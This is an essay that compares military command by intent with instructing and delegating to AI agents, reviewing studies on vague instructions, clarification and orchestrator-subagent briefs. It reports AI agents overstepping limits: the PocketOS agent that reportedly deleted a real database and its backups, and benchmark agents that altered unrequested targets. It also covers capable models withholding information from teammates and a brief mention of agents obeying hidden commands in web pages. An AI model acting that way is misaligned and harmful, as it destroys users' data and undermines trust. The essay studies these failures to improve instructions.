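Command by intent hardly depends on shared danger. The World Economic Forum's *5 things the military can teach your company about agility* (2018) quotes someone from the military who said that nobody can be ordered to run at a machine gun. Armies need exceptional trust because they ask people to risk their lives. Joe needs less of it because he is only asking his engineers to work on the right product.

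Command by intent can be useful to companies even without an enemy, because customers and competitors can change faster than headquarters can follow. But it is useful only where there is some turbulence of this kind. Where exports held up, decentralized firms grew no faster than centralized ones. Bungay calls Moltke's approach "perfectly adapted" to business in the twenty-first century, but this goes too far, since he himself accepts that standard procedures work well for repetitive tasks.

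### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the method can fairly say that critics hold companies to a standard that armies do not meet. Eitan Shamir, who has written a book on mission command, argues in reading notes published by the Royal Australian Air Force that no military can fully adopt Auftragstaktik as the Germans envisioned it. If armies can benefit from an imperfect version, companies may too. Chicago Booth quotes Nicholas Bloom, one of the economists behind the recession study, as saying that the best firms decentralize in hard times, just as the American military let soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq make more decisions than they would have in Korea or Vietnam.

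Defenders can also argue that disputed goals make a briefing more valuable. Senior managers can agree on a vague strategy document without noticing that they want different things. They are more likely to notice if they have to write one sentence saying which aim comes first, and more likely still once a subordinate explains what he will stop doing as a result. This seems to me the best argument for Bungay's method, provided somebody then settles the disagreement.

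None of these studies tested the briefing itself. A retail chain could do so fairly cheaply by briefing the managers of half its stores in Bungay's way and giving the other managers the same freedom but their usual list of targets. The researchers would then have to wait until something happened that neither the briefing nor the targets covered.

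## What must an instruction to an AI agent spell out?

Joe's engineers can ask him what he means, and they know without being told that they must not cut costs by switching off a client's service. People now give similar instructions to AI agents, which might not ask for clarification or recognize such unstated limits.

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The model only produces text, so software called a harness supplies its context and tools and runs its actions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle: the model proposes a step, such as deleting a file, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step until the job is done. Users can insist on approving every step, but Anthropic says that users of its agent Claude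 Code approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests. If users approve nearly everything, a lot depends on the original instruction.

Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent was given a task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. Its instructions did not confine it to that copy, and it reportedly deleted the company's real database and backups, disrupting the car-rental firms that relied on them.

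### Two pieces of advice

In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) recommends something close to mission command. He advises people who write test tasks for agents to keep instructions brief, put the final goal first and leave the method open. He thinks they too often prescribe steps instead of describing how the finished system should work. But he also wants the instructions to define the outcome fully. As a rough test, two experts who read the same description should write checks that accept the same solutions.

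This is good advice for test tasks, which run in a controlled environment where a mistake does little harm. Bercovich would restrict the method only to prevent cheating. A mistake can do more harm when a user's agent has access to a real database.

The opposite advice is to give detailed instructions, because an agent that lacks information will guess. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how much this matters by making parts of complete instructions vague or removing them.

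### Removing one part at a time

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or compiling a sales report. Each task had one complete instruction and six defective ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. The goal was the result the user wanted, the context covered which sources and tools to use, and the constraints covered what the agent must not open or do. The researchers ran five models in each of four harnesses, three times on every version of each task, for 20,160 runs in total. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and kept to the constraints.

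| Instruction | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

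Low scores for unclear goals were almost unavoidable, because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted got no answer, and the run counted as incomplete. One complete instruction was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only named the file. With the goal missing, 80 per cent of runs ended with the task unfinished and no constraint broken.

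Unclear context mostly made the agents search more. When the context was ambiguous, they used about 69 per cent more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than with complete instructions, and still succeeded much less often.

Huang and colleagues scored every version against the constraints in the complete instruction, including those they had removed, so the zero in the last row does not show that agents disregard limits. In one task, the agent had to find times for a meeting and draft an invitation. The complete instruction prohibited opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool for fetching a packet carried a warning that it exposed credentials. The version without constraints omitted the prohibition and the warning and told the agent to use any readiness or validation material that appeared useful, so an agent that followed it would break a rule it had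 not been given.

The zero therefore means that no agent completed a task while obeying rules it had not been given. The request encouraged agents to break at least some of those rules, and a new clerk given the same request would probably have opened the same packet. When the agents knew the rules, they followed them in 98.7 per cent of runs.

The last row is still a useful warning, because agents completed slightly more tasks with the constraints missing than with full instructions. A user who checked only the finished work would notice nothing wrong. The test with ambiguous constraints was somewhat fairer, because the meeting request still prohibited clearly secret material. But the request also described the packet as something used to complete the submission, so even a careful agent might have thought it was allowed.

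Success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of success with defective ones. The two GPT models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models when success was averaged across the six defective versions. Switching from one harness to another also affected models differently, raising one model's average success by 8.6 percentage points and lowering another's by 8.1.

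### The wrong branch

Ji and colleagues looked more closely at what agents do when they guess. Their test, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 families of routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository or silencing an alert. They based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They worded each job in 32 ways, producing 2,208 prompts that varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The correct action was the same for all 32 versions of a job. A program checked whether the agent had changed the right thing, the wrong thing, or more than it needed to.

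The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness. In their abstract, they report that 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs crossed at least one boundary, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those in which the agent stopped or asked a question, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent. The higher range measures the risk of letting an agent act on a vague instruction, while the lower range measures how often a vague instruction led to a violation.

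Agents performed worst when the instruction left the target unclear. When it named a unique target, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6 per cent, and agents changed something they should have left alone in 75.1 per cent. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing correct runs from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent.

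This comparison depends partly on the design. If "the old one" fits several branches and only one counts as correct, an agent that guesses will usually be wrong. There is also no common scale for comparing a vague target with a vague action. The result is a good reason to name the target exactly, but weaker evidence that a vague action does little harm.

The agents acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread through a shared system (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would have been contained (65.5 per cent). They did more than the job required most often when the work involved shared controls, such as the rules that route traffic to a company's servers. This happened in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic and 77.2 per cent on infrastructure, compared with at most 37.6 per cent on any other kind of work. In the model of two battalions crossing a river, these would be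 jobs with a high weight on coordination, and Ji and colleagues similarly recommend keeping a person involved in them.

The exact rates will soon be out of date. Ji and colleagues tested small or inexpensive models, and Huang and colleagues polished their paper with a newer model than any they had tested. Better models will probably guess more accurately, but they still cannot read a rule that nobody has written down.

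### When agents ask

If an instruction leaves something out, the agent can ask for it. In AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6 per cent when context was missing and only 4.9 per cent when constraints were missing. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every request had brought a complete answer, and the agent had then done as well as it did with full instructions, success would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent with missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent with missing constraints.

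This is probably because people and agents both ask about gaps they can see. *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from long tasks, gives the example of an instruction to send a report to "the team", which immediately raises the question of which team. But an instruction that omits a prohibition may look complete. Ji and colleagues similarly found that agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the action became vaguer. High stakes made little difference.

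Overall, agents in UnderSpecBench asked questions in 1.7 to 44.5 per cent of runs, depending on both the model and the harness. One model asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with its maker's harness but in 10.5 per cent with another, where it more often stopped after describing what it might do. Ji and colleagues suspect that the model asks more when the harness offers a tool for asking.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that telling a model to ask for clarification is not enough. In its experiments, prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asks for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions and judges correctly whether to ask in about 84 per cent of all cases.

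Users cannot easily write complete instructions, because they often discover what they want only after seeing a wrong answer. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the literature and write reports. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that three junior researchers had reworded after getting an answer. In 176 cases, the last version added information, most often about scope, such as a period or a place. When the team removed such details from test questions, the agents' reports were still supported by the evidence they cited, but they met the user's needs less well. Even when the agents noticed that details were missing, they often carried on without asking.

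A backbrief might reveal problems the agent wouldn't think to ask about. An agent that explained its plan for the meeting would mention the validation packet, and the user could then object. None of these studies tested this.

### Meaning, wording and changes of mind

A good subordinate responds to what the commander means, however he phrases it. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, measured how far five open models do the same by asking them to estimate quantities in areas such as personal finance, travel and health. They changed a key detail in each question, such as someone's income, to create different requests. They then reworded each request ten ways by translating it through several languages and back, and collected about 1.8 million answers.

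One study divided the variation in each model's answers into three shares: differences between requests, differences in wording, and remaining randomness. If a model understood the user perfectly, wording would have no effect. Differences between requests explained about 20 per cent of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50 per cent in the three larger ones. But the larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so they were not better in every way.

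All five models are fairly old, and estimating a household budget is very different from running a server. Kunievsky and Evans also use "intent" to mean what the user is asking, not why. Their experiment tests whether a model can identify what is being asked however it is worded, but not whether it can use the purpose behind the request.

Users also change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks into conversations in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. The eight models they tested produced fully correct results in 57.6 to 64.0 per cent of cases when given the final version of the task at once, but in only 18.4 to 26.4 per cent in the hardest conversations.

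The length of the conversation alone did not explain the loss. When the researchers stated the task at the start and then added harmless confirmations, the average score was 0.734, close to the 0.778 for a single instruction. When the same number of turns included real changes, the average was 0.469. Summarising the conversation hardly helped, perhaps because a summary can keep both an old requirement and its replacement. The Sixth Army had a similar problem in Lorraine in 1914, when successive messengers gave it different aims.

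A separate program that kept a list of current requirements raised the average on conversations of medium difficulty from 0.367 to 0.467. Even a perfectly accurate list raised it only to 0.549, because the old conversation still misled the model. A user who has changed an instruction several times may therefore do better to start a new conversation with the final version.

### How much method helps?

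*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met 41.1 per cent of unstated requirements by default. But prompts that left requirements unstated were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording. Stating every requirement did not consistently help either, because requirements can conflict and models can follow only so many instructions.

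Programmers often give coding agents something like standing orders, in a file that the agent reads before every job. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files. About 76 per cent explained how to run tests and 71 per cent gave implementation details, but only 15 per cent contained security requirements, which are an important kind of limit on the agent's work.

Context files such as AGENTS.md seem to do little for the quality of a coding agent's work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested four coding agents and found that the files increased the cost and the number of steps without significantly changing how often the agents succeeded. The agents generally followed the instructions, running more tests and exploring more widely. The study recommends including only specific instructions that the agent could not find in the code, much as the elder Moltke advised for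 orders. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three code repositories, though it could not rule out an effect of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

These results give some support to Bercovich's advice to leave the method open, but the files contain background information as well as instructions about method. The studies do not show what happens when a user prescribes the steps for a particular task.

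### Is ordinary language fit for command?

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, written for the Australian Army, Jamie Freestone (2026) doubts that better instructions can solve the problem. Freestone contrasts ordinary language with programming languages, in which each expression has one meaning and the programmer has to supply everything the machine needs. Ordinary language evolved among people who both cooperated and competed, so it is full of ambiguity and depends on shared context. If someone asks an agent to book a flight for "next Wednesday", it may be unclear which Wednesday they mean.

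Armies reduce the ambiguity by using standard formats for orders and having people repeat messages back. But like Pigeau and McCann, Freestone thinks that part of a commander's intent stays implicit. He argues that nobody, human or machine, can extract it from the words alone, and that language will stay ambiguous even as models improve. So he would limit agents to low-stakes work such as summarising documents, require them to backbrief their users, and forbid them to issue orders.

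His point about implicit intent explains the zero in AM-Bench well. But the same experiment counts against his broader claim that ordinary language can never command machines reliably. Its complete instructions were mostly in plain English, and agents kept to the stated constraints in 98.7 per cent of runs. A failure rate of 1.3 per cent would be far too high for weapons, but it is hard to blame all the failures on the language.

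Freestone also underrates a drawback of his preferred alternative, a program without ambiguity. Such a program is the purest form of detailed command, and it works only in situations the programmer foresaw. The battalion at the river needed an order it could still follow after the bridge was gone, and ordinary language can express such an order.

Freestone is more convincing when he warns that language models do not reliably separate instructions from information. A battalion commander who finds an enemy leaflet telling her to turn back knows it is not an order, but an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden command may carry it out. Freestone adds that nobody can court-martial an agent, so armies cannot trust it the way they trust an officer.

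### Compared with a military order

The parts of a military order show what these experiments covered.

| Part of the order | At the river | Closest test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task and end state | Get tanks across and hold the road by dark | Unclear goals in AM-Bench; vague actions in UnderSpecBench |
| Situation | Where the fords, the engineers and the neighbouring units are | Unclear context in AM-Bench; unclear targets in UnderSpecBench |
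| Constraints | Stay east of the railway | Ambiguous and missing constraints in AM-Bench |
| Method | Advance by the eastern road | Standing files that mix method with background |
| Purpose | Stop the enemy's army escaping tonight | None |

Agents need the first three. The user should state the result he wants, the exact thing to change, and what is off limits, even if it seems obvious. Constraints need particular care because agents seldom ask about missing ones and the finished work may not show that anything went wrong.

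There is little evidence on whether an instruction should specify the method, and armies are not entirely consistent about it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which includes method in the commander's intent but bases mission orders on the principle of "what not how".

None of these studies tested the effect of telling an agent the purpose of its task, although several use the word "intent". UnderSpecBench uses it for the action the user wants, and Zhang and colleagues use it for the current list of requirements. The studies also didn't make any task impossible halfway through, which is when knowing a commander's purpose is supposed to help.

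Knowing the purpose of an instruction might help an agent. Suppose a user asks it to delete an old database because the company is paying to store data nobody uses. If the agent finds that customers are still using the database, it can infer from the reason that it should stop. But the same reason could lead it to delete other databases that look unused, much as German generals read an order "to destroy the enemy" as permission for whatever they already wanted to do. Until someone tests how agents respond to such reasons, a user who gives one should also say which databases the agent may delete.

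## What is lost when one AI agent instructs another?

In many systems, the user instructs an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task and assigns the parts to other agents, called subagents. The orchestrator writes the subagents' instructions itself, so it can leave out something the user said or add something the user didn't. For example, a user can list exactly which databases may be deleted, but the subagent that does the deleting may never see the list.

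### The brief and the report

Agents delegate mainly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. Suppose a user asks for the release years of five books, and finding each year means reading 40,000 tokens of web pages. An agent that does all the work itself ends up with 200,000 tokens in its context, and models often get worse as their contexts get longer. An orchestrator with five subagents can avoid this:

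1. The orchestrator reads the user's question, makes a plan and writes a brief for each subagent.
2. The harness starts each subagent with a fresh context, which holds only its standing instructions and its brief. The subagent cannot see the user's question, the plan or the other briefs.
3. The subagent searches, opens pages, runs into errors and tries again, all within its own context.
4. It writes a short report, and the harness passes only the report back.
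5. The orchestrator combines the reports into an answer, or sends out more subagents if something is missing.

If each report is 200 tokens long, the orchestrator reads 1,000 tokens of results instead of 200,000. But the subagent has no information about the user's aim beyond the brief, and the orchestrator has none about the search beyond the report. The subagent also has no equivalent of the rehearsal that the battalion commander at the river attended with her neighbours.

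Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes what happens when the brief is too short. At first, Anthropic let the orchestrator give instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. All three had interpreted the instruction sensibly. Anthropic then made the orchestrator give every subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries, which work like the zones that armies assign to neighbouring units.

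Anthropic also had to tell the orchestrator how much effort to put into a question, because early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple ones. Anthropic now suggests one agent for finding a fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes one of the system's prompts, which tells subagents to "observe, orient, decide, act" in a loop devised by John Boyd, the colonel who objected to synchronizing people.

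On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, an orchestrator with subagents did 90.2 per cent better than a single agent. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. According to Anthropic, though, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. The company thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem. The comparison shows that a team can make good use of many tokens, but not that dividing the work is better than giving one agent the same number of tokens.

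### The wrong song

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on questions that are very easy to divide. Each question asked for up to five unrelated facts, such as the release years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates won, countries' growth rates, or the launch years of products. A single agent could search the web itself. Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to assign each fact to a subagent. Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could also answer from memory. The orchestrator and its subagents were always copies of the same model.

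The researchers asked about facts from before the models' training data ended and about later facts, which the models could not have learned in training. The table shows the average accuracy of four models on each of the four kinds of question.

| | Earlier facts | Later facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

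On average, delegation did worse on later facts, although its rules allowed up to twice as many searches. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5, the best of the four when working alone, fell from 0.89 to 0.35 on recent growth rates under forced delegation. Qwen3, a much weaker model, improved with forced delegation in six of eight conditions.

Stojanovska and colleagues trace part of the loss to details that orchestrators added to the task. When a question included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, as briefed, so the user got a wrong answer. Added details often help when the orchestrator recognises the item. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified what kind of work a book was, it was right 93 per cent of the time for earlier books but only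 6 per cent of the time for later ones.

The wording of the questions partly explains these guesses. The quoted example begins "Determine the release year for each of the following" and lists five titles without calling them books. Someone who reads all five can probably guess that they are books, but a subagent receives only one. Copying the user's whole question into every brief would take very few tokens and might have prevented the mistake, but the experiment did not include this.

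Orchestrators also lost track of failures. Websites often block automated visitors. A single agent sees the refusal and can look elsewhere, but a subagent may return an answer without mentioning it, and the orchestrator may then send another subagent to the same page. On items where a website refused access, single agents got 73 per cent right, compared with 54 per cent under forced delegation and 52 per cent under optional delegation.

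The obvious remedy is a duty to report, so the researchers told subagents to list every page they could not open. On questions about recent growth rates, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44 with forced delegation and from 0.43 to 0.51 with optional delegation. But the accuracy of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, fell from 0.73 to 0.64 and from 0.70 to 0.62 in the same two conditions. Each condition had 30 questions, which makes the scores uncertain by about 0.10 either way, so chance could explain both the gains and the losses. Even with this instruction, GPT-5 was about half as accurate with subagents as it was alone.

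Orchestrators sometimes rejected correct reports. One subagent found that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator put the date at 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Such challenges explain little of the loss, because they occurred in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. In 6 to 9 per cent of cases, orchestrators assigned the same task again after receiving a correct answer, which mostly wasted effort.

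All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well write better briefs. The questions were also too short to show delegation at its best, because five book titles will rarely fill a context window, though the board members of every company in an industry might. The study is good evidence that a brief and a report can lose information even when the task is simple, but weaker evidence about whether delegation is worth this loss on large tasks.

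### Summaries of summaries

Agents also hand unfinished work to a successor, for example when their own context is full. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost in these handovers, using 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the player has first made one further move. The player has to work out these rules from what happens.

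One agent played each game eight times and remembered everything. In the other setup, eight agents played once each, in sequence, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. Three hundred characters is enough, because the games' designer could fit all the rules into a note of that length, and agents who received the designer's note nearly always won.

All six models learned less in the chain. After eight agents, the chain had usually got about as far as the single agent had after four games. Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models in 2026, did worse in the chain. In the second half of each series, it averaged 4.57 points out of 5 with its full memory and 4.12 in the chain.

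Liu then changed one part of the handover at a time. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it had lost most:

| What each player has to go on | Average score, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | 4.24 |

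A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had played all the games, so replacing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the record to 300 characters in a single step lost 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note lost another 1.82 points, or 70 per cent of the total loss.

These ten games exaggerate the effect, because Liu chose them for their large losses and some of those losses were probably bad luck. Across all 56 games, writing notes from the full record still recovered about 60 per cent of the points that the same model lost (0.39 of 0.64).

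Liu's explanation is that agents write down what they have understood. A rule that takes several games to discover begins as a few odd observations, and a writer who doesn't know that they matter will leave them out. The next agent then cannot combine them with its own. The notes support this. When GPT-6.1 Sol had stated a rule correctly in one note, the next note also had it right 89 per cent of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 per cent of the time. Almost nothing was lost in games that the model could win within two attempts. Similarly, the report to division about the bridge left out the standing piers because nobody who passed it on knew that they might matter to an engineer.

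Changing the writer's instructions hardly affected the scores, whether Liu asked agents to revise the old note instead of starting afresh or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing longer notes helped more. At 1,500 characters, ordinary notes did about as well as the 300-character notes written from the record, probably because they had room for observations that the writer could not yet explain. Liu recommends keeping the full record outside the agent's working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

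The games are artificial, so the loss may be much larger or smaller in other work, such as software development. Liu also studied successors rather than levels of a hierarchy, but an orchestrator that writes a subagent's brief from one it was given is also summarising a summary.

### When more agents help

Every message between agents loses something, so a team needs some advantage to make up for the loss. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Unlike in Anthropic's comparison, the single agent and the teams had the same tools and the same total budget. The table shows the results for teams led by an orchestrator, averaged over the models.

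| Task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 32% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, one subagent can read the news while another reads company filings and a third studies the business, and none needs to know what the others have found. The steps in the Minecraft tasks, however, have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, but only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory. This fits the two-battalion model,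 in which acting separately works well only when the units depend little on each other.

The researchers also looked for a general rule, and found that once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, extra agents usually didn't help, because there was less left to gain and the messages still used up part of the budget. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), treats this threshold more cautiously, as a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle. It reports that the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 per cent of the cases used to check it, which came from the software and command-line tasks.

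The threshold is more useful for deciding when not to add agents. In the table, an orchestrator made results worse on all three tasks where the single agent averaged above 45 per cent. But of the three tasks below that level, only financial analysis gained much, and the command-line tasks got worse. An agent that does poorly alone may need a team or a better model, and the choice depends partly on whether the work divides into independent parts.

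The nine models are from 2025 or earlier, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each. As models improve, a single agent will pass the threshold on more of today's tasks, which is the point of the journal version's title. But people will presumably also give agents larger tasks, some of which will not fit into one context.

### Teaching orchestrators to delegate

Ordinary text probably gives models few examples of good delegation, so Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) produced their own in *SearchSwarm*. Their rules required an orchestrator to brief each subagent like a new colleague, explaining why the subtask mattered to the whole question, what was already known, what was still uncertain and what had been tried or ruled out. Subagents had to cite a source for every important conclusion so that the orchestrator could check it. The orchestrator kept the larger decisions,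 such as which hypothesis to pursue and when to stop.

They had models answer research questions under these rules, then trained a fairly small model on the orchestrators' records from runs that ended in a right answer. For some examples they paired a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents, since unreliable reports would force it to check more carefully. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model scored 68.1, up from 43.4 before training.

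This shows that a model can learn to delegate productively, but not how much of the gain comes from better briefs. The starting model had no way to manage a context that was filling up, so almost any method of saving space might have helped it. Another model of the same size had already scored 67.9. Lan and colleagues also included the task's purpose in the brief alongside several other kinds of information, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of stating the purpose.

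The subagents could not delegate any further, so the system had only one level of delegation. Each additional level would add another brief and another report, and the losses might multiply, as misunderstandings of a commander's intent do.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers longer chains and proposes a framework for delegation between agents, and between agents and people. Before an agent commits to a task, the agent and the delegator would discuss what it involves. The final specification would define roles, resource limits and how often to report progress. If circumstances changed or an agent fell behind, the delegator could reassign the work.

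Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. This zone is wide for current models because they comply with most requests that don't break a safety rule. A small misunderstanding could therefore pass down a long chain of agents without any of them questioning it, much as the subagent looked up the song without asking whether the user wanted one. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a harmless-looking request is ambiguous enough to challenge.

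The framework is a proposal, and parts of it may conflict with the measurements. Under it, an orchestrator would keep dividing a task until it could verify the result of each part. This would work well for software with automatic tests. But a judgment about which of two conflicting sources to trust may be no easier to verify when it is divided, and each division adds another brief that can go wrong. The framework partly allows for this by having agents do short, simple and low-risk tasks themselves.

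### Subagents compared with officers

An orchestrator and its subagents are often copies of the same model, so they have more in common than any two officers. GPT-5 still misled its own copies. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reports that models that do well alone often do much worse when they have to collaborate. Shared training helps two agents interpret a term in the same way, but it cannot give a subagent the user's request.

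Copies of a model also tend to share blind spots. In another case from *Lost in Delegation*, GPT-5 told a subagent that *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel, was a film. The subagent came across evidence of the novel three times but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted the answer. An officer from a different branch of the army might have noticed something was wrong.

A common goal does not guarantee cooperation either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes an experiment in which eight models had instructions to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though sharing it carried no penalty. Small incentives to share helped these models, while explicit rules for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that did poorly because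 they lacked skill at the task. The models had no careers to protect, so the rivalry that divided the panzer generals does not explain why they withheld information.

Subagents don't know their orchestrator personally, but this may not matter much. Liu's new agents did as well as experienced ones once they had the full record, and length of service made no visible difference in Shattuck's experiment either. Subagents' failure to ask questions probably matters more. In many systems they return a single report, and agents given vague instructions by people often guess when they could ask.

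The biggest advantage of agents over officers is that an orchestrator can copy its entire context to a subagent almost instantly. A general would need days to explain as much, and would forget some of it. But copying everything fills the subagent's context and uses tokens on every call, which removes much of the benefit of delegating. It would take fewer tokens to copy only the user's exact words into every brief and keep the rest in a file that the subagent can read when it needs to.

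The table compares some military remedies with the nearest equivalents for agents.

| Military practice | Equivalent for agents | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks and boundaries | Four-part briefs | Anthropic's experience, without a controlled comparison |
| A purpose with every task | Briefs that explain why the subtask matters | Good results, but only together with other changes |
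| The purpose two levels up | The user's own words in every brief | No direct test |
| Backbrief | The subagent explains the task before starting | No test, though Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar |
| Duty to report problems | A list of pages the subagent could not open | One model's scores rose and another's fell |
| Going back to the original reports | Notes written from the full record | Recovered most of the loss for the stronger models |

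A backbrief would not have corrected the misunderstanding of the question about *The Night We Met*. The subagent would have said it was going to look up a song by Lord Huron, and the orchestrator would have approved, because it had made the same mistake first. A backbrief can reveal that two agents understand a task differently, but when they share a misunderstanding, one of them has to check the user's original message to find it.
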